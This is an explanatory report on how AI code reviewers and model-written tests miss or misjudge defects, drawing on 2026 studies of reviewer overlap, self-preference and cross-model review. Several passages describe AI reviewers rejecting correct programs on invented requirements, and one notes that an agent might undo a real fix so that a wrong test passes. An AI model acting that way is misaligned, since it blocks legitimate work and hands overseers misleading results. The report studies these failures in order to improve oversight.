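A team cannot estimate how much its reviewers' errors overlap from review records alone, because the records omit any defect that every reviewer missed. With 100 defects and the 15% blind spot described above, two reviewers would each find 70 defects and together find about 82. Measured against those 82, each reviewer would seem to catch 85% of defects, when the true figure is 70%.

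The team therefore needs a set of defects that someone found by other means, such as user reports, tests based on the specification or an audit by people. They should come from the team's own authors, since reviewers may do much better on another model's errors. Each reviewer then examines every defective change separately, without seeing the other verdicts. If two reviewers each miss 60 of 200 defects and both miss 39 of them, then m is 0.3, the joint miss rate is 19.5% and the correlation is:

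r = (0.195 − 0.3²) / (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.5

Repeating each review helps to distinguish defects that a reviewer cannot catch from those it missed by chance. A reviewer with a 20% chance of catching a defect would miss it five times in a row about a third of the time, so five misses do not prove that it can never catch the defect. The team should also include correct changes in the test to count false alarms, and record how many of the reported defects the coder actually fixed. Littlewood and colleagues add that finding many faults does not necessarily make a program reliable, because some faults cause far more failures than others.

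A team can test whether a model is especially lenient toward its own work by having every model review known errors from all the models, including its own. *Verification Mirage* (2026) did this with questions about medical images, without telling the reviewers which model had written each answer. Even after adjusting for how lenient each reviewer was overall and how convincing each model's errors were, the analysis found that every model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models.

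Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. If every reviewer misses the same 15 defects in a sample of 100, the true share of defects that they all miss could plausibly be from about 9% to 23%. The team also has to measure this share again when it changes a model, a prompt or the documents that its reviewers can read.

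## Why does a reviewing agent approve work that breaks the specification?

A reviewing agent often approves faulty work because it lacks information it needs to notice the problem, such as the original request, a related file or a list of earlier objections. Even with the right documents, reviewers overlook requirements that nobody implemented, and some reject so much correct code that their valid warnings are hard to pick out.

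The material a reviewing agent reads limits the problems it can find. Review usually starts from a diff, a list of the lines that a change adds and removes. The reviewer may also receive the author's description, the test results and access to the rest of the code.

| What the reviewer reads | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Only the changed lines | A requirement that nobody implemented |
| The changed lines and the plan | A requirement that the plan left out |
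| One file | A mismatch with another file |
| One change at a time | Damage that builds up over many changes |
| Only the latest version of a change | An earlier objection that nobody dealt with |

### Reviewing code without a statement of intent

Zietsman argues that review without a specification is circular. The reviewer can find places where the program would crash or contradicts itself, but it can't tell from the code alone that a program consistently does the wrong thing. A reviewer from another developer may share fewer of the coding agent's errors, but it still has no record of what the person wanted. On this argument, good review needs both a different reviewer and an outside reference.

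A model knows a great deal from training, so the argument is too strong if it means that the reviewer has only the code to go on. In Zietsman's first experiment, Claude reviewed five functions five times each without a specification. The functions had textbook bugs that a model can recognize from training, such as a wrong leap-year rule, and Claude caught every bug every time.

The second experiment used bugs that break the conventions of a particular trade. At first the functions came with short descriptions that happened to state the right convention, so Claude could compare the code with the description. After Zietsman made the descriptions neutral, Claude caught three of the five bugs in every run, a fourth in four of the five runs, and the fifth in none. The function with the fifth bug estimated interest rates by drawing a straight line between known values, whereas bond markets use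 a logarithmic method. In all five reviews, Claude questioned whether the data were sorted and declared the function correct.

A reviewer's general knowledge can also be wrong. One function in the third experiment swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jets (30 minutes) and piston aircraft (45 minutes). In all five runs, Claude missed the swap and stated the swapped figures as the official rule. Small clues in the code also affected whether a reviewer caught a bug. Amazon's reviewer caught one in a gas-industry function five times out of five, but only twice after Zietsman removed an unused line that hinted at the answer.

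These experiments compared reviewers that had no specification with tests that targeted each planted bug, and the tests caught all the bugs. The experiments show that reviewers can miss violations of obscure rules. But apart from the accident with the descriptions, Zietsman never gave a reviewer the specification, so the experiments do not measure how much having it would have helped.

### Requirements that nobody implemented

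When code omits a requirement, the reviewer has no faulty line to object to. To notice the omission, the reviewer has to work out what should be there and then look for it.

*SLR-EVAL* (2026) suggests that agents are poor at spotting omissions. It tested 23 agents on 58 real design proposals from seven open-source projects, including Linux and Python. Each agent read the first version of a proposal, along with the project's code and earlier proposals, then listed the proposal's faults and how to repair them. The study scored each list against what the project's own experts had raised in discussion. Omissions made up 58.0% of the faults the experts found, but the agents identified only 22.8% of these omissions on average, a lower rate than for ambiguous, inconsistent or ineffective statements.

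One proposal for Kubernetes, which runs programs across many computers, would let an application divide its processes into groups and start each group's processes together. But it did not specify whether one group could start if another group in the same application could not. A reader who checks the proposal sentence by sentence will find nothing wrong, because the gap appears only when someone asks about that case.

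The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest effort setting, scored 0.447 out of 1, and 35.6% of the criteria were met by no agent. These scores may understate how useful the agents are, because the agents got no credit for valid criticisms that the experts had not made.

The agents in *SLR-EVAL* reviewed designs, not code. Reviewing code against a complete specification should be easier in one respect, because the specification lists what to look for. But a reviewer that has only the team's plan would have to notice that the plan was missing a rule to catch the reusable password-reset link, and the *SLR-EVAL* agents found that kind of fault least often.

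### Defects between files and between changes

Two files can each look correct and still not work together. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (Calboreanu, 2026) describes an audit of the written instructions for a system of seven Claude agents. The instructions filled 7,152 lines in eight files and included the format in which the agents passed data to one another. Claude reviewers found 51 inconsistencies over nine rounds, with repairs between rounds.

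In the first two rounds, each reviewer read a single file. Reviewers found all five mismatches in the data formats in the fourth round or later, after they had begun comparing files. In one of them, an agent's instructions called a field "priority_score," while the next agent's instructions told it to look for "fix_priority." Calboreanu thinks this could have produced empty results without any error message. Even a skilled reviewer could not have found this mismatch by reading only one of the files.

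The reviewers read all eight files together from round six onward but did not report the "priority_score" mismatch until round eight. Two full reviews had therefore missed it, unless a repair introduced it in the meantime. Models from four developers did better on a 114-line miniature version, finding a planted mismatch between files in 11 of 12 runs. The amount of material therefore seems to matter as well as access to it. Calboreanu did not test whether one full review with the final checklist would have found as much as the nine rounds.

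Changes can also conflict with the design of the whole program. The software company 37signals let designers build features for Basecamp 5, the latest version of its project-management product, by prompting AI. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DHH*, the company's chief technology officer, David Heinemeier Hansson, recalls that many of their pull requests could perhaps be justified individually but, "taken all together, destroyed the architecture of the system." People had to repair the code by hand.

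Hansson gives part of the explanation in 37signals' July 2026 podcast *AI challenges in software development*. A human programmer who receives an awkward request will often suggest a much simpler version that is nearly as good. The AI just carried out the request, even if that took 700 lines where 35 would do. The company eventually had a senior programmer review code changes from designers and junior programmers. The senior programmer could throw out the code and keep the idea.

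Neither account mentions AI reviewers, so Basecamp is an example of approving changes one at a time rather than of a reviewing agent failing. Hansson also thinks AI made the product better overall, and says in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview that things have changed a lot since the trouble in February. But an AI reviewer that compared each change with the request that prompted it could have approved them all, because feature requests rarely mention the architecture. Zietsman thinks checking code against unwritten design intentions like these is a good use for AI review, provided the reviewer can read the whole codebase.

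### Objections lost between rounds

A reviewer that sends work back has to keep track of its objections when the next version arrives. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,269 reviews of real pull requests, which averaged 3.8 rounds each. In each round, a model had to list the defects and mark each one as new, still open, resolved or reopened.

The best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, found 63% of the defects, and 58% of the defects it reported were real. Most models did worse in later rounds. Haiku's combined score for finding defects and avoiding false alarms fell from 0.65 in the second round to 0.52 in the eighth, although few reviews lasted that long.

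Experienced programmers then sorted the missed defects by cause.

| Why the model missed the defect | Share of misses |
|---|---|
| It stopped tracking a defect that was still open | 25.1% |
| It did not follow the effects of a change into other files | 23.4% |
| It did not reason about what the code was supposed to do | 22.3% |
| It treated a partial repair as complete | 15.2% |
| It believed the developer's claims without checking the code | 6.5% |
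| Other | 7.5% |

The models lost track of open defects even though their input included the earlier discussion, so giving a reviewer the history is not enough to make it follow up on every objection. A separate list of open objections might help, but Zheng and colleagues did not test one.

Poor tracking also causes false alarms. In 32.5% of them, the model reported a defect that the author had already fixed. The exact rates may not apply to current agents, because the study used small or older models and more than a fifth of the defects were cosmetic.

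### Do reviewers favor their own work?

If a model prefers its own work, it will be lenient when it reviews code that another copy of it wrote. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues reported that models favored their own summaries of news articles, and that the better a model was at recognizing its own writing, the more it favored it. In newer tests, much of this apparent favoritism turned out to have other causes.

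One is that a model may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. Another is that it may choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it to judge. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated favoritism from both. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly and measured how often it preferred its own wrong answer to a better one. Then they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

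self-preference = P(prefers its own wrong answer) − P(prefers another model's wrong answer)

On short Python tasks, Llama 3.3 70B preferred its own wrong program 38.7% of the time. It preferred other models' wrong programs 29.7% of the time, so only 9 percentage points were self-preference. Across all the experiments, this kind of comparison removed 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the 2024 experiment on summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo were harder on their own inferior summaries than on other models'. A small bias remained in code, where seven of eleven models favored their own wrong programs by about 1 to 10 points.

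A reviewer that runs on the same model as the coding agent can be lenient without favoritism. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that models prefer their own wrong answers particularly on problems they are bad at solving, which are also the problems where the coding agent is most likely to have made a mistake. The same study found that reasoning longer before giving a verdict reduced this bias, but Roytburg and colleagues found that it helped inconsistently and sometimes made Qwen models more biased.

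Being told who wrote the work may affect a model's rating more than recognizing its style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose story elements from a fixed list and rate one another's choices from 1 to 7. When the models did not know who had made a choice, the researchers found no overall self-preference after adjusting for quality and excluding two models that put more than 80% of their ratings on just two neighboring scores. But the models rated a choice about 0.4 points higher on average when a label described it as their own than when the label credited another language model, whether or not the label was true.

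Story elements are very different from code, and the evidence on whether models favor their own work when authorship is hidden is mixed, since the models in *Verification Mirage* were more lenient toward their own errors even without knowing whose they were. If authorship labels have the same effect in code review, an agent that reviews its code in the session where it wrote it would be somewhat too lenient. These studies mostly found modest effects, though, and a reviewer free of them still couldn't check a requirement it had never seen.

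### Rejecting correct code

Reviewers also reject correct work. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a written requirement and a program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. Each task had a correct program and a faulty one, and the models could not run either. The first of three prompts asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a repair if the answer was no. The table shows how often the models rejected correct programs from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises.

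| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

Every model rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest, and models usually accepted fewer faulty ones too. GPT-4o accepted 3.7% of the faulty MBPP programs when it only had to answer yes or no, and almost none with the longer prompts. Asking a model for problems and repairs seems to make it stricter in general, but not better at telling correct programs from faulty ones.

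Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 model explanations for rejecting correct programs. In 48.2%, the stated reason was faulty logic, often without an input on which the program would fail. In another 14.1%, the stated reason was an invented requirement. Some rejections may have been reasonable, since a short exercise can leave details unclear. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and a reviewer that can run the code can check whether a suspected error is real.

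False alarms make a real warning less informative. Let p be the share of changes that are faulty, c the share of faulty changes that the reviewer rejects, and f the share of correct changes that it rejects. The chance that a rejected change is really faulty is:

P(faulty, given rejected) = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose 10 of every 100 changes are faulty and GPT-4o reviews them with the error rates it had on MBPP. With the yes-or-no prompt, it rejects nearly all 10 faulty changes and about 32 correct ones, so 23% of its rejections are right. With the longest prompt, it rejects all 10 faulty changes and about 79 correct ones, so only 11% of its rejections are right. The reviewer catches slightly more faults with the longest prompt, but each rejection is much weaker evidence that the code is wrong.

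If the coder acts on every objection, it will rewrite a lot of correct code and may add behavior nobody asked for, because some objections rest on invented requirements. If the orchestrator instead starts to overrule objections, it will overrule some real ones, and faulty changes will go through even though the reviewer noticed the problems.

### Reviewers given written rules

Written rules can make a reviewer's comments more relevant. In *SGCR*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025) gave a reviewing system 140 rules that experienced developers at HiThink Research, a Chinese company, had written for its Java code. The topics included security, performance and business logic. The researchers measured how many of the system's suggestions developers put into the final code.

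| Reviewing system | Suggestions that developers adopted |
|---|---|
| Model without the rules | 22% |
| Model that looks for problems first, then checks them against the rules | 29% |
| Model that receives the rules from the start | 37% |
| Both methods combined | 42% |

The full system made 279 suggestions, of which developers adopted 117. Without the rules, the model made 248, and developers adopted 55. Wang and colleagues combined the two methods because they worried that a model with a list of rules would treat it as a checklist and overlook other problems. The combination did better, which fits that concern. The system also merged comments from several runs of the model, so the rules may not account for all of the improvement.

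Adoption measures whether developers found the comments useful, but not how many defects the reviewer missed. Even with the rules, developers did not adopt 58% of the suggestions. The rules were also standing policies for all the company's Java code, not specifications for particular changes. A rule that every password-reset link must work only once would have exposed the fault in the example, but the list would not have included a requirement for a single feature.

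## Does a reviewer from a different model catch more?

A reviewer from a different model often catches errors that the author's model misses. But in the experiments with the clearest gains, the outside reviewer was also the stronger model, which could explain most of the benefit. Weaker outside reviewers added little, and one broke more programs than it fixed.

Suppose Claude writes a program, and the team asks another developer's model, in a new session, to review it as a security expert. If this review finds more bugs than Claude's own check did, several differences could explain the result. The reviewer is a different model, has a different role, and has not seen the conversation in which Claude wrote the code. It may also be more capable than Claude or have received different documents. Few experiments change only one of these factors.

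### A new session

In a fresh-context review, the reviewer works in a new session that cannot see how the author produced the work. There is some reason to expect this to help. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) cites a test by Ken Tsui in which 14 models, on average 64.5% of the time, failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when the text came from outside.

Song had Claude Opus 4.6 write ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, and planted five errors in each. Claude then reviewed every piece under four conditions, three times each. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported problems that match a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors that the reviewer found):

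F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| How Claude reviewed its work | What it could see | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Once, in the same session | The whole conversation | 27.1% |
| A second time, in the same session | The whole conversation and the first review | 21.7% |
| In a new session | The original request and the work | 23.8% |
| In a new session | Only the work | 28.6% |

The only solid result from these comparisons is that reviewing in a new session beat reviewing a second time in the old one. The first version of the paper reported that a new session also beat a single review in the old session, but that advantage came from the first of three runs and disappeared when Song averaged them. Even the solid result has a flaw, because Claude reviewed in Korean in the old session but often in English in the new one. The scoring program compared comments with Korean descriptions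 of the errors, so it may have given the English reviews too little credit.

*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) found no benefit from a separate reviewer on 105 programming contest problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77% of them whether it had no review, criticized and revised its own code, or had its code reviewed by a separate call to the same model.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) calls it "plausible and not established" that a fresh-context reviewer's errors overlap less with the author's. Testing this would require running the same review prompt on the same work, once inside the author's session and once outside. Song ran nearly this test, but the reviewer in the author's session could also see the original request, while the best-scoring reviewer in a new session could not.

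### A different role

A team can also keep the same model and change the reviewer's job. Qiu and Gill did this by adding a critic that checks the review. The reviewer and critic exchange comments for up to five rounds before the coding agent edits the code. This cycle repeats until the reviewer and critic immediately agree that they see no flaws. Qiu and Gill compared this with MARS, an existing method in which three reviewers work separately and a fourth agent combines their verdicts. Every agent ran Claude Sonnet 4.5.

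| Arrangement | Contest problems solved | Agreement with human review comments (F1) | Real software issues fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 77% | – | 71.6% |
| One reviewer | 77% | 0.495 | – |
| Two separate reviewers | 75% | 0.503 | – |
| MARS | 82% | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Reviewer and critic | 87% | 0.457 | 75.2% |
| Reviewer and critic, with a rule about evidence | – | 0.533 | – |

Pairing the reviewer with a critic raised the share of contest problems solved by ten percentage points over a single reviewer. A different model cannot explain this gain, but extra work may explain some of it. The single reviewer's comments led to one round of edits, while the pair could send the code back repeatedly. On 500 real issues from Python projects, an agent with the pair solved 3.6 percentage points more than an agent without reviewers, and used about 4.5 times as many tokens.

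Qiu and Gill compared the pair's comments on 100 real pull requests with those of human reviewers, and the reviewer and critic initially scored worst of the arrangements tested. In one case, the critic pointed out a real bug, the reviewer dismissed it with a confident argument that cited no code, and the critic gave in. Qiu and Gill call this "false consensus." They then required the critic to state whether each objection rested on specific code. If it did not, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed or refuted the suspected bug. This raised the pair's score from 0.457 to 0.533, the best of any arrangement. But Qiu and Gill developed the rule from failures on the same 100 pull requests they used to test it, so it may help less elsewhere.

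Discussion can also make a program depart from its specification. One issue asked for a new option in the table-writing code of Astropy, an astronomy package. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately, and the critic did not reject the question as irrelevant. The coding agent added a reading function that nobody had requested, and its change failed the project's tests. Without reviewers, the agent had made a smaller change that passed.

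Dividing review by specialty has less support. Rajan (2025), in *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory*, reported that four automated checkers, for correctness, security, performance and style, were far better than one. That claim compares their combined accuracy on 29 programs, 72.4%, with their average individual accuracy, 32.8%. The correctness checker alone scored 75.9%. On the full set of 99 programs, the combined system was 68.7% accurate. Calling every program buggy would have scored 71.7%, since 71 of them had bugs.

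Those checkers also applied fixed rules, such as searching for known insecure patterns, so their results are weak evidence about what specialist reviewing agents would add.

### Song's test of outside reviewers

In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song gave the same 30 pieces of work, with their 150 planted errors, to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model reviewed every piece three times with the original request and three times without it. With the earlier Claude reviews, this made ten conditions and 900 review sessions.

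| Reviewer, in a new session | F1 with the request | F1 without the request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (the author's model) | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0% | 27.0% |

GPT-5.4 scored highest, but its lead over Claude's best condition was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than Claude's single review of its own work in the same session (27.1%). A reviewer from another developer was therefore not necessarily better.

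Combining reviews from the two models gave a clearer gain. In the first run without the request, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two Claude reviews in separate new sessions together found 64 (42.7%). The difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22). Claude and GPT-5.4 still tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been independent, they would have found about 96 together.

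This does not establish that the difference between the models caused the gain. Replacing one of the Claude reviews with one from GPT-5.4 makes the reviewers less alike, but it also brings in a model that seems better at this task, since one GPT-5.4 review found as many errors as two Claude reviews.

Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews helps separate these explanations, because it keeps the stronger reviewer but removes the mixture. On the 29 pieces of work with complete records in Song, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of 4.1 percentage points (interval −2.1 to 10.3). GPT-5.4's strength could therefore account for most of the gain over two Claude reviews, but the interval is too wide to rule out a useful benefit from mixing models. A cleaner test would use an outside model exactly as good as Claude at finding errors and include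 work by several authors.

The models appear to have different blind spots. Two Claude sessions shared 52% of the errors that either one found, compared with 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 37% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But overlap also falls when one reviewer finds fewer errors than the other, as Flash did. Outside reviewers also raised a characteristic false alarm, claiming that a feature or tool did not exist, apparently because they did not know about it. At least 136 of their 1,995 unmatched comments were of this kind.

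The results by type of work are more discouraging for coding teams. On the ten pieces of code, Claude in a new session scored 40.7%, higher than any outside reviewer. GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% with the request and 29.8% without it. The outside models did best on the tutorials, where all six of their conditions beat all four of Claude's. Song did not test these differences for significance, and ten pieces of each type is a small sample.

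#### Withholding the request

Removing the original request lowered GPT-5.4's score by 0.2 points and raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash by 2.2 and 3.0 points. Song suggests that a reviewer without a list of requirements looks harder at whether the work makes sense on its own. But the changes are small, and Song did not test them. Flash's gain falls to 0.9 points if failed reviews are counted as finding nothing.

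The result is also a poor reason to hide a specification from reviewers, because many of the planted errors were wrong facts or contradictions, which a reviewer can find by reading only the work.

#### The excluded records

Song left out 44 of the 900 sessions. Thirty of these made up one complete run of Claude's same-session reviews. In that run, 92% of the descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files, so they may not have been genuine model output. The other 14 were reviews by outside models that crashed, timed out or returned unreadable answers.

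Including the excluded run, which had scored poorly, lowers the score for Claude's single same-session review from 27.1% to 24.5% and makes a new session look better by comparison. The remaining Claude records also have no original output to check against, and Song treats them as unverified. Nobody checked the automatic scoring by hand, and it could credit a comment that pointed to the right line but described the wrong problem.

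### Claude and Codex reviewing each other

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each review both its own code and the other's on 116 medium and hard Python contest problems. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex tool, and the paper calls it Codex. The reviewer received the problem and the draft but could not run the code or see any test results. It then had to submit either the original draft or a new version as the final program. They used hidden tests to check whether that program was correct.

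| Author | Reviewer | Problems solved | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | 71.6% | – | – |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Claude's reviews raised the success rate of Codex's drafts by 18.1 points. Codex's reviews of its own model's drafts raised it by 12.9 points, so more than two-thirds of the improvement didn't require a different model. Codex's drafts solved six more problems when Claude reviewed them than when Codex did.

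Claude's strength is a likely explanation for those six problems. It solved 91.4% of the problems alone, and because a reviewer could replace the whole program, Claude could fix a draft by solving the problem again. When Claude reviewed Codex's drafts, the results came close to Claude's alone, but no combination of author and reviewer did better than Claude alone. When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, the results fell toward Codex's own level.

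As reviewers, Codex and Claude each fixed three of Claude's ten failing drafts, but Codex broke 13 working drafts while Claude broke three. In one case, Codex replaced a correct solution that used a sorted list with a faulty one that used a different data structure. The instructions probably encouraged such rewrites, since every review had to end in a complete program. Xiang and colleagues suggest making the reviewer decide first whether the draft needs any change. A reviewer that could run both versions might have kept the one that worked.

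A difference between models cannot explain why Codex's drafts improved when Codex itself reviewed them. Codex spent an average of 39 seconds on a draft, compared with 86 for Claude, so it may have checked its work less while drafting. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics and logic problems, where models that already checked their work while solving a problem gained almost nothing from a separate review of their own answers. These were DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, which used phrases such as "let me check" in 73% and 96% of their solutions, compared with only 1–2% for older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. If Claude also checks its work while writing, it would find little more in a second review.

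One of Claude's 26 fixes did not improve the code, but only removed formatting marks around a program that had kept the testing software from reading it. Xiang and colleagues caution that they cannot separate the effect of which model reviews which from the effect of the gap in ability between the two models. The difference between Claude reviewing Codex and Codex reviewing Claude was not statistically significant.

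### Reviewers that only comment

A reviewer that can only comment cannot directly break a working program. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, tested this arrangement with Claude and Codex on 20 tasks, such as finding bugs and looking for gaps in tests. One model analyzed an existing codebase, and the other criticized its finished answer. A separate Claude model judged whether accepting any of the criticisms would make a substantial difference.

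Eight of the 20 reviews (40%, 95% confidence interval 19.1% to 63.9%) contained a substantial criticism. Codex made one of six of Claude's ten answers, and Claude did so for two of Codex's ten. The contest problems would suggest the opposite result. However, the two models reviewed answers to different tasks, and with only ten reviews each, a gap this large could easily arise by chance. Xu and Chen also had no same-model reviews for comparison, so a new Claude session might have found the same problems in Claude's answers.

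A more basic danger is that a failed review can look like an approval. In simulated tests, an earlier version of Xu and Chen's software accepted a favorable verdict as a completed review when the reviewer had received only 1% of the material. Another fault made the software count reviews as complete when the reviewing program had ended with an error. Xu and Chen fixed both faults, but they had not recorded enough information to tell whether the second had affected 25 observations in a follow-up study, so they set those observations aside and started collecting again. A team that uses an outside reviewer needs to confirm that the reviewer received the whole change before treating a lack of objections as approval.

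### Which change caused the gain?

Some apparent gains are probably chance. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, planted defects in eight pieces of code and ran each review setup on them three times. A setup with a second pass found the defect in 22 of 24 attempts, against 14 of 24 for a single pass. If all the attempts were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance only 1.7% of the time. But they were not independent, because a reviewer that caught a defect once usually caught it every time. Counted by case, the second pass did better on five of the eight and worse on none:

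probability of a split this one-sided by chance = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 6.25%

Two of Kwon's setups also used identical instructions for their first pass, yet one found 15 defects and the other 20. Song's results varied just as much. In its three runs in a new session without the request, Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors. The 56.7% for the mixed pair relies on the best of these runs. Still, every mixed pair found more of the errors than any Claude pair did. Across all combinations of runs, the mixed pairs found 44.7–56.7% and the Claude pairs 30.0–42.7%.

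The best evidence that the difference between models itself matters comes from outside programming. Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checking those of related models, and most from checking those of unrelated models. The gain was also smaller when the two models' answers were more alike. Part of this pattern may reflect how good the models that wrote the answers were, since the unrelated ones could be weaker or stronger than the related ones. But the pattern fits the evidence from separately written programs, where combining different models also helped more than using one repeatedly.

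If the reviewer does better than the author when each works alone on the same tasks, as Claude did on the contest problems, any gain from the review most likely comes from using a stronger model. Having that model write the code may then work better than having it review. The gain is more likely to come from the difference between the models when the reviewer is no stronger than the author but reliably catches something the author's model keeps missing. Gemini, for example, reliably caught one of Zietsman's planted bugs that three other reviewers kept missing.

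If the author's own model improves the work in a new session, as Codex did, the gain can't come from using a stronger or different model. It could come from the fresh context or from the extra effort of a second attempt. A team can find out which by giving the same model the same prompt and the same amount of work in the old session and in a new one, and repeating both several times. Until someone has done that with current coding agents, extra effort is the safer explanation, because Song found no reliable advantage for a new session over a single review in the old one.

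## Which tests and outside checks catch what the team missed?

Checks catch what a team missed when they compare the code with a standard from outside the team, such as the specification or a trusted older program. Tests that agents write from their own code often build its faults into the expected results. Test scenarios hidden from the agents, comparison with another program and mathematical proof can expose faults that pass the team's own tests, but they can't expose a mistake that the standard shares with the code.

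### The oracle problem

In testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether a program's output is right. It may be a person, a reference program or an expected answer in the test. The oracle problem is that choosing an input is often much easier than knowing the right output for it.

In the password-reset example, any tester could have opened the same link twice and found that the program accepted a new password both times. The tester would then have had to decide whether it should. The plan did not forbid reusing a link, so a tester who trusted the plan might have written a test that expects the second attempt to succeed. Such a test would be worse than none, because it would fail once somebody repaired the fault, and an agent might then undo the repair to make the test pass.

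Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured the two parts of a test's job separately. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program behave differently from a correct one. It detects the fault only if its oracle also rejects the faulty output:

detected = triggered and (program's output ≠ expected output)

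In one study, five models wrote Python programs for tasks from four benchmarks, and each program was compared with the benchmark's reference solution. From the faulty programs, the study kept 6,066 faults that fewer than a quarter of the available tests triggered. Suites of model-written tests triggered 32–39% of these faults on average but detected only 1–2%. Selecting faults that are hard to trigger lowers the share triggered, but it does not explain why the tests detected so few of the faults they triggered.

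### Tests that confirm a fault

One reason is that a model can usually see the code when it writes the tests. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) used 318 methods from 17 real Java projects, each in a faulty version and a version the project had fixed. Eleven models wrote tests from each version. Some ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 13 configurations. The researchers ran every test on both versions. They called a test misguided if it passed on the faulty code and failed on the fixed code, and effective if it did the reverse.

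One of the methods, StringUtils.equals, compares two pieces of text. Java can hold text in several kinds of object, and the method should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" in any of them. The faulty version returns false when the kinds differ. A model given this version wrote a test asserting that "abc" in one kind of object does not equal "abc" in another.

When the models saw the faulty code, 3.8% of their tests were misguided and only 3.0% found the bug. When they saw the fixed code, 0.5% were misguided and 8.5% could find the bug. A team doesn't have the fixed code before it discovers the bug, so it could not achieve the second pair of figures, but they show how much seeing the faulty code harms the tests. Most tests were neither misguided nor able to find the bug. About 94% of the tests that passed on the faulty code also passed on the fixed code, so a typical suite was mostly sound but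 did not exercise the bug.

The model configurations that wrote the most bug-finding tests from fixed code also wrote the most misguided tests from faulty code, with a correlation of 0.90. Part of this is because some models write more tests of every kind, but the correlation was still 0.72 when both were measured as shares rather than counts. A model that is better at testing may therefore be better at working out what a faulty program does, and then write tests that treat that behavior as correct.

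Repeated attempts made the problem worse. When a test failed to run, Zhao and colleagues returned the error message to the model and asked for a revision, much as a coding agent's loop does. After three rounds in which the models could see the faulty code, they had gained an average of about 18 bug-finding tests and 32 misguided ones.

High coverage doesn't reveal the problem either. Coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. A companion study, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026), found that coverage can help compare models when the code is correct and the tests are meant to catch future mistakes. When the code might already be faulty, coverage was not a reliable sign that tests would find the fault. A test can run every line of the password-reset program and still be written to accept the wrong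 behavior.

Some tests pass whether or not the code works. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) found that agents' test suites were far more comprehensive than human ones overall, but some of their tests still passed after the researchers replaced the function under test with an empty stand-in. Claude Code had the highest average rate of such tests and typically wrote more than seven times as many tests as the human baseline, so the number of passing tests is a poor measure of what a suite checks.

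### Why adding a description was not enough

Zhao and colleagues tried to make tests less dependent on the faulty code. They asked a model to describe what each method was supposed to do, then had it write tests from the description. In one version, the description replaced the method's body. In another, the model received both.

| What the tester received | Misguided tests | Bug-finding tests | Methods whose bug a test found, of 318 |
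|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 138 | 104 | 45 |
| Faulty code and description | 146 | 122 | 52 |
| Description only | 113 | 187 | 73 |
| Neither | 64 | 95 | 55 |
| Description written after a search for faults | 87 | 230 | 87 |

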